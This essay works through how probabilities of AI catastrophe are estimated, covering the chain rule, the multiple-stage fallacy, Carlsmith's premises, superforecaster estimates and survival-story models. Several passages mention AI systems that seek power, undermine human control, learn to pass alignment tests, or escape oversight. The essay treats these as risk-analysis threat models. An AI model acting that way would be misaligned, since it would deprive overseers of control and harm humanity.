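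Whether a dispute matters in practice also depends on the decision. A precaution that is justified whenever the risk exceeds 5% is justified in all six cells. If a halt to development is justified only when the risk exceeds 20%, a gap of 3 points is never enough, but a gap of 40 points is enough if P(E) is above 25%.

People often disagree about both P(E) and the gap. Suppose Ana gives an explosion an 80% chance and puts the gap at 40 points, for a total of 42%. Ben gives it a 20% chance and puts the gap at 5 points, for a total of 11%. If Ana persuades Ben only about P(E), his total rises to 14%. If she persuades him only about the gap, it rises to 18%. She has to persuade him of both to get him to 42%. If she has persuaded him of only one, she may think he is being stubborn, even though he has updated correctly.

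### Evidence about the gap

A company could test its oversight by planting known flaws in research that AI carries out, counting how many its human reviewers and monitoring systems catch, and repeating the test with each new model. If the detection rate stayed high as models became more capable, there would be less reason to fear that an explosion would escape human control. But Cotra warns that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI would try to undermine human control, and that training may just teach models to do well on existing alignment tests.

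It would also help to know whether AI speeds up safety research as much as other AI research. Companies could report the two speedups separately. They could also publish how long they take to find, understand and fix a problem, which matters a great deal if progress is about to become ten times as fast. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they decide to use a new system more widely internally, and where AI influences high-stakes research decisions.

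Evidence about slow progress matters just as much. The gap would shrink if people turned out to manage an explosion well. It would also shrink if they managed gradual change badly, perhaps by ignoring repeated warnings or slowly handing their influence to AI, but that would be bad news because P(D|not E) would have risen.

The effect on checks and balances is the hardest to study in advance. War games could show how officials might react to a rival's sudden lead, but the players would know the lead wasn't real, and a few games would be weak evidence about what a frightened government would do.

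## Multiplying the premises, and when the product misleads

Estimating P(E) or P(D|E) usually requires combining several smaller estimates. An explosion requires AI that is good at AI research, for example, and a catastrophe after one requires people to fail to control the result. People who combine such premises using the same simple rule still get very different answers.

For three claims A, B and C, the rule is

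**P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B).**

Mathematicians call this the chain rule. It holds for any number of claims, whether or not they are related, as long as each probability is conditional on all the earlier claims being true.

### Nielsen's calculation

Around 2010, Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, applied the chain rule to three events from a 1993 essay by the science fiction author Vernor Vinge:

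- A: people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years.
- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence, and soon far surpass people.
- C: this transforms the world so completely that Vinge calls the result the "post-human era".

C can't happen without B, and B can't happen without A, so the probability of all three is the probability of C. Nielsen asked what range a reasonable person might give each factor, rather than arguing for particular values. He excluded values near 0% or 100% because they would require an understanding of intelligence that nobody had. People are also routinely overconfident. In a 1960 experiment, people who said they were 100% certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time.

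| | Widest range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) | 10% to 90% | 20% to 80% |
| P(B\|A) | 10% to 90% | 20% to 80% |
| P(C\|B) | 20% to 90% | 30% to 80% |
| Product, P(C) | 0.2% to 73% | about 1% to 50% |

To get 0.2%, a person has to be as sceptical as Nielsen allows about all three events. He concludes that anyone who dismisses the idea altogether needs a deep and careful argument. That is fair, but much of the conclusion comes from his chosen ranges, which exclude near-certainty in either direction.

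His limits on P(A) also look dated now that AI does a substantial share of AI research. If A is certain, the widest range for C becomes 2% to 81%, which is still very wide because B, the explosion itself, remains uncertain. Since the transformed world in C could be a good one, an argument for catastrophe needs at least one more factor.

### Adding a step

One of Nielsen's readers objected that it is easy to add steps. For instance, the computers would have to take some interest in the world before they could transform it, instead of retreating into virtual worlds of their own. The reader argued that this step, B′, is less than certain, so including it should lower the final probability.

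Nielsen replied that adding B′ changes nothing. If C requires B′ and B′ requires B, then P(C|B) = P(C|B′) × P(B′|B), so the two new factors multiply to the old one. Someone who had put P(C|B) at 50% had already allowed for computers that ignore the physical world. If they put P(B′|B) at 70%, they have to put P(C|B′) at about 71%. The same reasoning applies to solar flares and extinction, which another reader complained he had forgotten. Anything that could stop people from building the computers already counts against P(A), whether or not it has a step of its own.

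The first reader's point was that if 20% to 90% seems a reasonable range for a step that nobody understands well, people will tend to use it for each of the two new steps as well. The product then runs from 4% to 81% instead of from 20% to 90%, and the bottom of the widest range for C falls from 0.2% to 0.04%, although nobody has learned anything about AI. With ten steps at 10% to 90% each, the range would run from one in ten billion to 35%, so even someone who chose the highest number for every step would have to think the conclusion unlikely.

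Nielsen's mathematics is correct, but the danger his reader points out is real. If two equally likely steps are to keep the original range of 20% to 90% when multiplied, each needs a range of about 45% to 95%. The more steps someone divides an argument into, the closer to 100% the probability of each step should usually be.

In the same exchange, Nielsen offers a good way to catch the mistake. Suppose someone thinks four further things must happen after people invent these computers, such as their owners letting them run freely, and gives each a 50% chance. Each estimate sounds modest, but together they imply that people who had built such computers would keep them locked away about 94% of the time. Hardly any important technology has stayed locked away for long, so some of the estimates must be too low.

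### When the estimates aren't conditional

People often have a view about how likely each premise is by itself, but haven't thought about how likely it would be if the others were true. They can't use the chain rule, but they can still work out limits on the probability that all the premises are true.

If three premises each have an 80% chance of being true and are independent, the probability that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2%. If the premises are only ever false together, that probability is 80%. If no two are ever false together, the probability that at least one is false is 20% + 20% + 20% = 60%, so the probability that all three are true is only 40%.

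In general, the joint probability can't be higher than the probability of the least likely premise, or lower than 100% minus the sum of the chances that each premise is false.

| Premises, each 80% likely | Lowest joint probability | If independent | Highest joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 64% | 80% |
| 3 | 40% | 51.2% | 80% |
| 5 | 0% | 32.8% | 80% |

In the last row, someone could find every premise very likely and still be certain that at least one is false, without contradicting themselves. Defending an argument's premises one at a time is therefore not enough to show that its conclusion is likely.

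Tadepalli's two conditions for an explosion held in 85% and 56% of the simulations. From those figures alone, the share meeting both could have been anywhere from 41% to 56%. Multiplying them gives 48%, close to the actual 49%, so the conditions were nearly independent in that model.

Even when calculated correctly, a joint probability is only the probability that all the premises are true. The conclusion is more likely than that if it could also come true when a premise is false. Suppose three premises that guarantee a conclusion have a joint probability of 51.2%, and the conclusion has a 10% chance when at least one of them is false. Its total probability is 51.2% + 10% × 48.8%, or about 56%.

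### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance of getting through each one, or about 2% overall. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. His chance of winning should then have been 25% by Silver's numbers, but the odds on prediction markets were 74%.

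Yudkowsky used this case to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone makes an outcome look improbable by splitting it into many stages and multiplying. He describes three errors that usually produce it:

- People multiply the probabilities that the stages seem to have today, when each should assume that all the earlier stages have succeeded. Even those who know this find it hard to change their minds enough about a surprise they have only imagined.
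- People overlook other ways to reach the outcome, so not every stage on the list has to happen.
- People avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list drives the product towards zero. Anyone who wants a low answer is also tempted to list more stages.

The markets' 74% implied roughly a 90% chance that Trump would get enough delegates and an 80% chance that the party's convention would nominate him if he did. Yudkowsky points out that those figures would have sounded very overconfident without a market to support them. Someone who had learned to distrust 90% estimates would have chosen lower ones and got a worse answer.

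Trump won the nomination, but this doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence that it was wrong. Someone who had really imagined Trump winning through to March should have expected him to do well afterwards, since a candidate who had won that much would be more popular than Silver had assumed.

Yudkowsky also attacked the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work, that is, whether people frozen after death could one day be revived. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replies that his probabilities were already conditional. For example, he gave a low chance that reviving him in a computer simulation would be too expensive, because a society able to do this would probably have very cheap computers. He saw only one likely route to success, so he hadn't left out important alternatives.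 He had also wanted cryonics to work, and would have signed up if his estimate had been high enough.

Kaufman concedes that it is hard to imagine earlier surprises vividly enough, and calls this a reason to take such predictions less seriously. His first version also had so many categories for "other" failures that they added up to a 75% chance of failing for unlisted reasons. But he still thinks the method is good. Businesses routinely use it to predict what share of potential customers will complete each step toward a purchase, and he says it does much better than guessing the final share directly.

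That defends multiplication well, but it is a weaker defence of multiplying guesses about AI, because nobody can count how many civilisations have kept control of an intelligence explosion the way a business can count how many customers complete each step. Still, "fallacy" is a misleading name, because the multiplication itself is sound. People go wrong by putting in the wrong numbers, or by treating the product as the probability of reaching the outcome by any route.

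### The same mistake in reverse

People can also make an outcome look too likely by listing many ways it could happen. If ten routes to catastrophe each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one of them happens is 65% if they are independent, and could be anywhere from 10% to 100% if they are not. If each route really has a 2% chance, and they are independent, the total is only 18%. People may hesitate to give a vivid disaster a probability as low as 2%, just as they hesitate to give a stage in an argument one as high as 98%. The routes may also overlap. AI that seizes power by hacking and AI that seizes power by manipulating generals could easily be one scenario counted twice.

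Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, gives an example in which caution alone produces a high estimate of risk. To survive superintelligence for the next hundred years, humanity must survive it in 2026, then in 2027, and so on. Someone who knows nothing specific about 2093 might put the chance of surviving that year at 99%. Using that figure for every year gives a 63% chance of catastrophe over the century. But people who reached 2093 would have survived 67 of those years, which would be good evidence that they had the problem under control or that there was no superintelligence to worry about, so the right figure for that year could be much closer to 100%.

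### Whether catastrophe or survival needs more to go right

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's report, in which catastrophe requires all six premises to be true, with a 2022 argument by Soares, in which any one of several conditions can cause a catastrophe. Humanity therefore survives in Carlsmith's model if any premise is false, but in Soares's only if every one of those conditions is avoided.

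Real outcomes often mix the two. A house fire kills someone only if a fire starts, the alarm fails and nobody wakes up in time, but the fire could start in dozens of ways. If the probabilities are consistent, it makes no difference whether someone calculates the chance of death or the chance of survival. But the framing affects which probabilities people choose and what they forget to include.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, a 2021 review of Carlsmith's report, Soares used a shorter version of the argument with three premises and gave them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%. Their product is 77%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%. If all three premises were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 37% to produce 5%, or about 92% to produce 77%. Both used the same structure, so the structure alone can't explain why they disagree.

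Soares suspects that even 77% is too low, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy and partly because some catastrophes wouldn't fit all three premises. For example, people might accidentally release a dangerous system that had never looked attractive to use. Most of the remaining hope comes from having more time than Soares expects. As in the later book with Yudkowsky, the argument doesn't depend heavily on AI improving AI, though Soares told Carlsmith that this could quickly make a system more dangerous after people lost control of it.

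Another reviewer, whose own six credences multiply to 30%, objected that Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to imagine one AI system, or one group of systems, and ask whether it would take over. Lasting safety requires that nobody anywhere releases a system that would. If twenty developers each independently have a 5% chance of releasing one, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Someone who pictures a single typical developer could therefore give a premise far too low a probability.

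Carlsmith agrees that such a world matters, but thinks that asking how humanity could reach an excellent future would bring in too many other issues, such as other threats and the misuse of AI that does what its owners want. He also defends breaking the argument into parts, because he says it is otherwise easy to overlook how many things have to be true, and readers can't tell which of them they disagree about. To guard against the multiple-stage fallacy, he rewrote the argument with fewer premises, and also in terms of what would have to be true for humanity to avoid catastrophe.

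He doubts that the main scenarios he left out account for more than half of the risk. But if they accounted for half, the true risk would be twice the product, or about 10% instead of 5%. This is a good reason to treat his 5% as an estimate for one set of scenarios, but getting to 77% would take much larger changes.

### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the usual approach around by asking how humanity could survive. They consider four ways:

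- Technical plateau: scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable AI that would destroy humanity.

They treat these as layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes must all line up for an accident to happen. Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail. Each percentage in the table is the chance that a layer works if the layers above it have failed.

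| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | "Alignment fan" | "Cultural plateau fan" | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's risk is more than 6,500 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates for each layer differ by only a factor of nine. Cappelen and colleagues think this method moves the burden of proof onto people who doubt the risk, who must explain how humanity will survive. If a doubter gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance, keeping the total risk below 5% also requires more than 75% confidence that alignment or oversight will work if both plateaus fail.

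This is useful because it makes sceptics state assumptions they might otherwise leave vague. It doesn't show that those assumptions are unreasonable, and a sceptic can fairly ask why the burden should be on one side at all. Besides extinction, "destroyed" here includes a drastic fall in population over thousands of years and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. The relevant period is a few thousand years, so the figures aren't comparable with Carlsmith's estimate for 2070.

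*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) argues that 6.25% is too low even for someone who has no idea how likely each layer is to fail. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. If half of the promising oversight methods depend on alignment, the chance that oversight works after alignment has failed is 25%, not 50%, and the risk rises to 9.4%. If a third of the methods depend on alignment and another third on a ban, the risk is 10.4%.

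Strictly, this doesn't correct the formula, because the 50% for oversight was already supposed to assume that the other layers had failed. But it shows how easily someone can write "if alignment fails" next to a number without thinking through how that failure would weaken oversight. Grossi also points out that a failed attempt at one layer can weaken another. If humanity tried to ban AI research and failed, powerful AI might still arrive, mainly by improving itself, after years in which human safety researchers had little money and fell behind.

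Counting layers causes the same problem as counting stages. Grossi adds a layer for survival stories that nobody has thought of and gives it 50%, which lowers the risk from 6.25% to 3.1%. If that layer is counted as four stories with a 50% chance each, the risk falls to 0.39%. Neither reduction is justified, because nobody has discovered any new protection. Sceptics can therefore commit the multiple-stage fallacy by listing many ways to survive just as easily as by listing many things that a catastrophe requires.

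Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, proposes using both approaches. Asking what a catastrophe requires gives a lower bound on the risk, because it may miss other ways a catastrophe could happen. Asking what survival requires gives an upper bound, because it may miss other ways to survive. Dung's main example of a missed way to survive is a world with many superhuman AI systems, in which the aligned ones keep the others in check.

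In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is in principle an upper bound, and are happy to add Dung's example as a fifth story. They doubt that they have missed much. If someone lists the obvious reasons a friend might skip a party, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, the friend could stay away for some other reason, but probably won't. This comparison favors their list, because people have a lot of experience with parties and none with superhuman AI. Even a fifth story with only a 20% chance of working when the other four have failed would lower the moderate optimist's risk from 6.25% to 5%.

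The bounds also hold only if the individual estimates are right. If Carlsmith's credence in one premise is much too high, his 5% may be above the true risk, and if a survival story is less likely than the moderate optimist thinks, 6.25% may be below it. The two figures are close by coincidence and cover different periods and different kinds of catastrophe, so they don't establish that the risk is about 5% or 6%.

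### The dispute over Bentham's Bulldog's estimate

A recent argument about the multiple-stage fallacy began with a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. The blogger put the risk that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%, after giving five reasons why it might not happen. As Harms sets them out, each assumes that the reasons before it have failed:

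| Why there might be no catastrophe | Chance |
|---|---|
| People never build superintelligent AI agents | 10% |
| Ordinary training is enough to align them | 70% |
| Better alignment methods work | 70% |
| People see AI nearly cause a disaster and shut it down | 60% |
| AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% |

Listing ways to survive, as Cappelen and colleagues recommend, gives a 2.6% chance that all five fail (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8). This is lower than Carlsmith's estimate, so the choice of framing doesn't settle whether the answer will be high or low.

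Bentham's Bulldog denies committing the multiple-stage fallacy, arguing that the probabilities are conditional and that an argument with several controversial steps does deserve some doubt. Harms replies that saying "this is conditional" isn't enough, and accuses the blogger of making all three errors Yudkowsky describes.

The complaint about conditioning is the most convincing. The blogger gives better alignment methods a 70% chance of success, the same as ordinary training, even though by then ordinary training has failed, which would suggest that alignment is harder than the blogger thought. Lowering the 70% for better methods to 40% would double the risk to 5.2%. If people also turned out to be worse at responding to danger, and the chance of a shutdown fell from 60% to 30%, the risk would be 9.1%. These revisions are only illustrations, and learning that alignment had failed could also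 lower the estimated risk, because visible failures might make governments more willing to act.

Harms also lists routes to catastrophe that the five reasons don't cover. People might deliberately use AI to commit an atrocity, humanity might gradually lose its influence, or one rogue system might succeed even though nearly all the others were aligned. The list is a good reason not to treat 2.6% as the total risk from AI, and Bentham's Bulldog didn't, giving misuse a separate probability of 8%. The rogue system is a more serious problem for the 2.6% itself, because the 70% for ordinary training has to be the chance that no misaligned system causes a catastrophe, which is much more demanding than most systems being aligned.

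The accusation that the probabilities are too close to the middle is harder to judge. A chance of 70% isn't wrong just because it is moderate, so the accusation needs separate evidence that alignment's chance of success is much lower. Harms offers some, including the antisocial behaviour of several chatbots, but the disagreement is then about AI, and naming the fallacy adds nothing to the argument.

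The estimate also includes the chance that people will ban or shut down dangerous AI. Harms objects to taking comfort from this, since that amounts to saying the risk is low because people might stop. For someone deciding whether to support a shutdown, the relevant figure is the risk without one. Removing that chance from the calculation raises the risk from 2.6% to 6.5%, before any of the other revisions.

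An intelligence explosion doesn't appear in any of the five reasons, but it could easily affect the 60% chance of a shutdown, because people would have less time between a near-disaster and a real one. Suppose an explosion has a 50% chance, and the chance of a shutdown is 30% with an explosion and 90% without. The average chance of a shutdown is still 60% and the total risk is still 2.6%, but the risk is 4.5% with an explosion and 0.65% without.

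### Testing a decomposition

Suppose someone thinks AI has a 90% chance of matching human researchers, and a 50% chance of causing an intelligence explosion if it does. They put the chance of losing control after an explosion at 40%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe after that at 50%. Multiplying these gives a 9% chance that all four happen.

One check is to merge two steps and estimate the result directly. The figures imply a 45% chance that an explosion happens. If the same person would give 70% when asked about that alone, at least one of the numbers is wrong. Splitting a step should also leave the product unchanged. If it doesn't, the person is probably choosing numbers that sound reasonable for any step.

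It also helps to describe the world each estimate applies to. The 40% for a loss of control should assume a world where AI has just made years of progress in months. Someone who bases it on how well companies control today's AI is estimating a different probability.

The same person should then estimate the chance of survival independently, by listing what survival would require or the ways it could happen. If the answer is 75%, the chance of catastrophe must be 25%, which leaves 16 percentage points for catastrophes outside the original argument, such as those caused by AI that improves slowly. If the person doesn't think these other catastrophes are that likely, either the 9% or the 75% is too low.

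Changing one number at a time shows where more evidence would help. Raising the 90% to 100% increases the product only from 9% to 10%, but raising the 40% to 50% increases it to 11.25%. An error of ten percentage points changes the product most when it is in the lowest estimate.

A step is worth splitting when there is separate evidence about its parts. Tadepalli's split between capability and efficiency makes sense because researchers can measure each. If both halves would be guesses, a single guess about the whole is usually safer.

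## Averaging over uncertain and correlated estimates

Someone who isn't sure how likely each premise is may estimate an average probability for each and multiply the averages. This can give a badly wrong answer even when every average is right. Suppose an argument has three premises and there are two equally likely cases. In one, each premise has a 90% chance of being true, and in the other, each has a 10% chance. The average for each premise is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 12.5%. But if the premises are independent within each case, the probability that all three are true is 36.5%, the average of 72.9% and 0.1%.

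| | Chance of each premise | Chance that all three are true |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable world | 90% | 72.9% |
| Unfavourable world | 10% | 0.1% |
| Average of the two | 50% | 36.5% |

The right answer is 36.5%, nearly three times the 12.5% that comes from treating the premises as independent. Each true premise makes it more likely that we are in the favourable world. Once one premise is true, the chance of being in that world rises from 50% to 90%, so the next premise has an 82% chance of being true instead of 50%. If that one is also true, the last has an 89% chance. Multiplying these conditional probabilities, as the chain rule requires, gives 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89, which is again 36.5%.

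In arguments about AI, the two worlds could be one where alignment is very hard and one where it is easy. If it is very hard, Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth premises all become more likely: safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, some systems in use seek power, and people fail to stop them. All three become less likely if alignment is easy. Carlsmith's credences are conditional, so in principle he has already allowed for this. But anyone who estimates the premises separately, or averages several people's answers to each one, can easily lose this correlation.

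An intelligence explosion and a failure to control it could also have a shared cause. Suppose there is an even chance that companies race each other recklessly. If they do, an explosion has an 80% chance of happening and would lead to catastrophe half the time. If they don't, the figures are 20% and 10%. The risk of catastrophe from an explosion is then 40% with racing and 2% without, which averages to 21%. Multiplying the average probabilities, 50% and 30%, would give only 15%. P(D|E) is 42% rather than 30%, because an explosion would be evidence that companies were racing.

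A shared cause can also make the chance that two premises are both true lower than the product of their separate probabilities. If AI systems misbehave often and clumsily, an early disaster is more likely, but so is a strict response that prevents a worse one. For example, one premise might have a 90% chance of being true in one of two equally likely worlds and a 10% chance in the other, while a second premise has the reverse. Each premise averages 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 25%, but if the premises are independent within each world, the chance that both are true is 9%.

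### Carlsmith's reviewers

Twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave their own overall probability of catastrophe by 2070, and half of them put it at 2% or less. The estimates ranged from Thorstad's 0.00002%, or one in five million, to Soares's figure of more than 77%. Thorstad gave a 75% chance that the systems in question would become possible, which was higher than Carlsmith's estimate. But he gave only a 0.1% chance to the premise that safe systems would be much harder to build, and 0.5% to the premise that humanity would permanently lose power. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave those two premises 75% and 95%.

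Nine reviewers gave a probability for each of the six premises. Averaging their answers to each premise and then multiplying the six averages gives 5.6%, while multiplying each reviewer's answers and then averaging the nine products gives 11.2%. As in the example of the two worlds, the results differ because reviewers who gave one premise a high probability tended to give the others high probabilities too. Kokotajlo, for example, gave every premise at least 75%.

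Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. He was one of the reviewers who raised the multiple-stage fallacy, and he evidently trusted his overall judgement more than the product.

### The superforecasters' estimates

Carlsmith reports another set of estimates in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to review his report. At first, in September 2022, 21 of them worked alone. They then challenged one another's views on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined in, and made their final forecasts in May 2023. The superforecasters' figures in the table are medians, except for the products.

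| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, alone | Superforecasters, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
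| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the figures above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The last five of the final figures multiply to 0.26%, and including the first lowers the product to 0.2%. Yet the superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%. Such a gap can arise without a mistake, because the product of several medians can be a number that no forecaster believes. Suppose three forecasters consider three premises, and each gives 90% to a different premise and 20% to the other two. The median for every premise is 20%, so the medians multiply to 0.8%, but each forecaster's own answers multiply to 3.6%.

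The product of the medians can also exceed the median overall estimate. It was three times as high when the superforecasters worked alone. So a product below the overall estimate, as in the final round, doesn't by itself show that anyone committed the multiple-stage fallacy.

Some superforecasters also gave overall estimates that didn't match the probabilities they gave the six premises. In the first round, one estimated 5% overall with premise probabilities that multiply to 0.007%, and another estimated 15% with probabilities that multiply to 0.4%. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't fit the premises, or found the product too low to believe.

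The superforecasters found Carlsmith's first three premises more likely than he did and the last three much less likely. He regards the last premise as largely a question of ethics, so he sees less reason to defer to forecasters on it. Replacing their 40% for that premise with his 95% raises the product of their estimates from 0.2% to 0.5%, which is still a tenth of his.

The same superforecasters' answers to a different question imply a higher risk. They gave human-level AI a 40% chance of existing by 2070 and, if it does, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2200 from such AI getting out of control. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, more than twice their 1% estimate. The later deadline and different definition of AI could explain the difference, but estimates clearly depend a lot on how the question is defined.

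Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat, because the superforecasters' written arguments hadn't moved him much, he already knew that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was, and he was unsure how far to trust forecasters on questions so far in the future. But he accepts that he had to lower it a little, since higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried.

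### "Dissolving AI Risk"

A 2022 contest entry by Alex Bates, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, takes people's uncertainty about the premises as its starting point. The Future Fund, a charitable fund, had offered prizes for essays that changed its mind about AI, and its own estimate of the risk was about 15%. Bates arrived at 1.6% as follows:

1. Bates asked 42 people, recruited through online forums where AI risk is a common topic, how likely they found six premises adapted from Carlsmith's. They were to assume that people invent human-level AI, and there was no deadline for the catastrophe.
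2. A computer picked one person's answer at random for each premise, usually mixing answers from several people, and multiplied the six.
3. It did this 5,000 times.
4. Bates combined the 5,000 results by taking the geometric mean of their odds. Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. Converting the result back to a probability gave 1.6%.

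Bates multiplied together the survey's average estimate for each premise and got 18.7%. When asked directly about the overall risk, respondents gave an average estimate of 23.2%.

The simulated results are often very low because one low probability among the six makes the product low even when the others are high. Six premises at 60% each give a product of 4.7%. Lowering one to 10% reduces the product to 0.8%, but raising one to 100% increases it only to 7.8%. More than half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, while about one in twenty gave 50% or more.

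Bates therefore argues that "means are misleading" and that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. Bates took the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord about why people see no sign of alien civilisations. Averages can certainly mislead. If a coin toss decided whether there would be ten billion civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but nobody should be surprised to find none.

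One critic replied that this works for the number of civilisations but not for a probability. If a coin toss decided whether the risk from AI was 3% or 33%, and nobody had seen how the coin landed, the risk would be 18%. The critic is right if the question is how likely a catastrophe is, which is what the Future Fund asked.

The range of possible risks matters more when people can find out which one they face. In a later reply to the same critic, Bates compared AI to a house that may have been wired by a terrible electrician. If it was, the house has a 50% chance of catching fire each year, and otherwise it has a 1% chance. Suppose the bad electrician wired one house in five. Until the owner knows more, the chance of a fire this year is 10.8%, which is the right figure for pricing insurance. But finding out who did the wiring would be very valuable, because the owner should replace the wiring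 if it is dangerous and can leave it alone if it is safe. Bates's advice to spend more on finding out whether AI is a high or a low risk therefore holds even if the 1.6% estimate is wrong.

It is much less clear that the simulations show how likely each kind of world is. One respondent might think that humanity's survival is a matter of pure chance, with even odds. Another might think that alignment is equally likely to be so easy that survival is 99% certain or so hard that disaster is 99% certain. Both would put the chance of survival at 50%, although the first thinks the risk is moderate and the second thinks it is either very low or very high. Bates recorded only the respondents' answers, so the spread of the simulated results mostly reflects how much they disagreed.

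Mixing different people's answers also destroys any connection between the premises. Bates accepted that this was an important weakness, and checked it by multiplying each respondent's own answers instead:

| | Geometric mean of the odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed at random | 1.6% | 9.65% |
| Each person's own answers | 2.3% | 17.3% |

Keeping each person's answers together, instead of mixing them at random, nearly doubles the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average), much as it did for Carlsmith's reviewers. Bates considered the effect on the geometric mean too small to undermine the approach, but the choice of average makes a far larger difference. The arithmetic mean is six times the headline figure when the answers are mixed at random, and above the Future Fund's 15% when each person's answers are kept together.

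### Which average answers the question

When someone is unsure which of several hypotheses is true but knows how likely each one is, the probability of an event is the arithmetic mean of its probabilities under the hypotheses, weighted by how likely each hypothesis is. This is the law of total probability again, with the hypotheses in place of E and not-E, and using any other average can lead to bad bets.

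One of Bates's critics gave an example with two coins. One coin is fair, and the other is equally likely to be a coin that lands heads 2% of the time or one that lands heads 98% of the time. A player wins only if both coins land heads. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, so overall it is 25%. A bet that pays $80 for a win and loses $20 otherwise earns $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of only 9%. At that probability the same bet would seem to lose $11 on average, so a player who relied on it would wrongly turn the bet down.

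The geometric mean is often a good way to combine several forecasters' considered estimates of the same event. Its defenders point out that it did this better than the arithmetic mean and the median in two large tests of real forecasts. Combining models whose assumptions can't all be true is a different problem, and one of those defenders recommends the arithmetic mean for it.

The median is the middle of a group's estimates and hardly moves when one member gives an extreme answer. It is a reasonable summary of expert opinion, but it can hide a serious minority view. If seven of ten equally credible hypotheses imply a 1% risk and the other three imply 60%, the median is 1% but the overall risk is 18.7%.

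The overall estimates of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers show how far the averages can differ. The calculation uses 77% for Soares, who gave a figure above that, and 0.001% for an anonymous reviewer, who gave a figure below that.

| | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve reviewers | 17% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| Without Thorstad | 18% | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| Without Soares | 11% | 2% | 0.8% |

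Leaving out Thorstad hardly changes the arithmetic mean but makes the geometric mean more than two and a half times as high. An answer as small as 0.00002% greatly lowers a geometric mean, and an answer of exactly 0% makes it zero. Bates avoided this by changing every 0% to 1%. Leaving out the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, as a reader suggested, raised Bates's headline figure from 1.6% to about 7%.

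The arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness. If one of ten people says 90%, the mean can't be below 9%, however little the others think of that person's reasons. Someone deciding whether to support a precaution should therefore weight the reviewers' views by credibility rather than equally. With those weights, the arithmetic mean is the right p for comparing costs and benefits. Someone who thinks Soares has a one in ten chance of being right about the risk can't put the risk below about 8%, even if the median reviewer puts it at 3%.

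### When the argument itself may be wrong

All these calculations assume that the argument behind the numbers is sound. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is really the probability given that the calculation has no serious flaw. By the law of total probability, the overall risk is an average of the risk if the argument is sound and the risk if it is flawed, weighted by the chance of each.

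Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 0.1% if an argument is sound and 5% if it is flawed, and there is a 10% chance that it is flawed. The total risk is then 0.1% × 0.9 + 5% × 0.1 = 0.59%, almost six times the 0.1% estimate. Most of the total comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so making the 0.1% more precise would change the total very little.

Ord and colleagues divide flaws into errors of theory, modelling and calculation. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin estimated from how the Earth cools that it was between 20 and 40 million years old, which was far too young. His theory was wrong because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of a 1954 American nuclear test understood the physics but left an important reaction out of their model, so they predicted at most 8 megatons and the bomb produced 15. Bates also makes a modelling assumption,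 that people's answers to different premises are unrelated, so the 1.6% could be wrong even if the arithmetic is correct.

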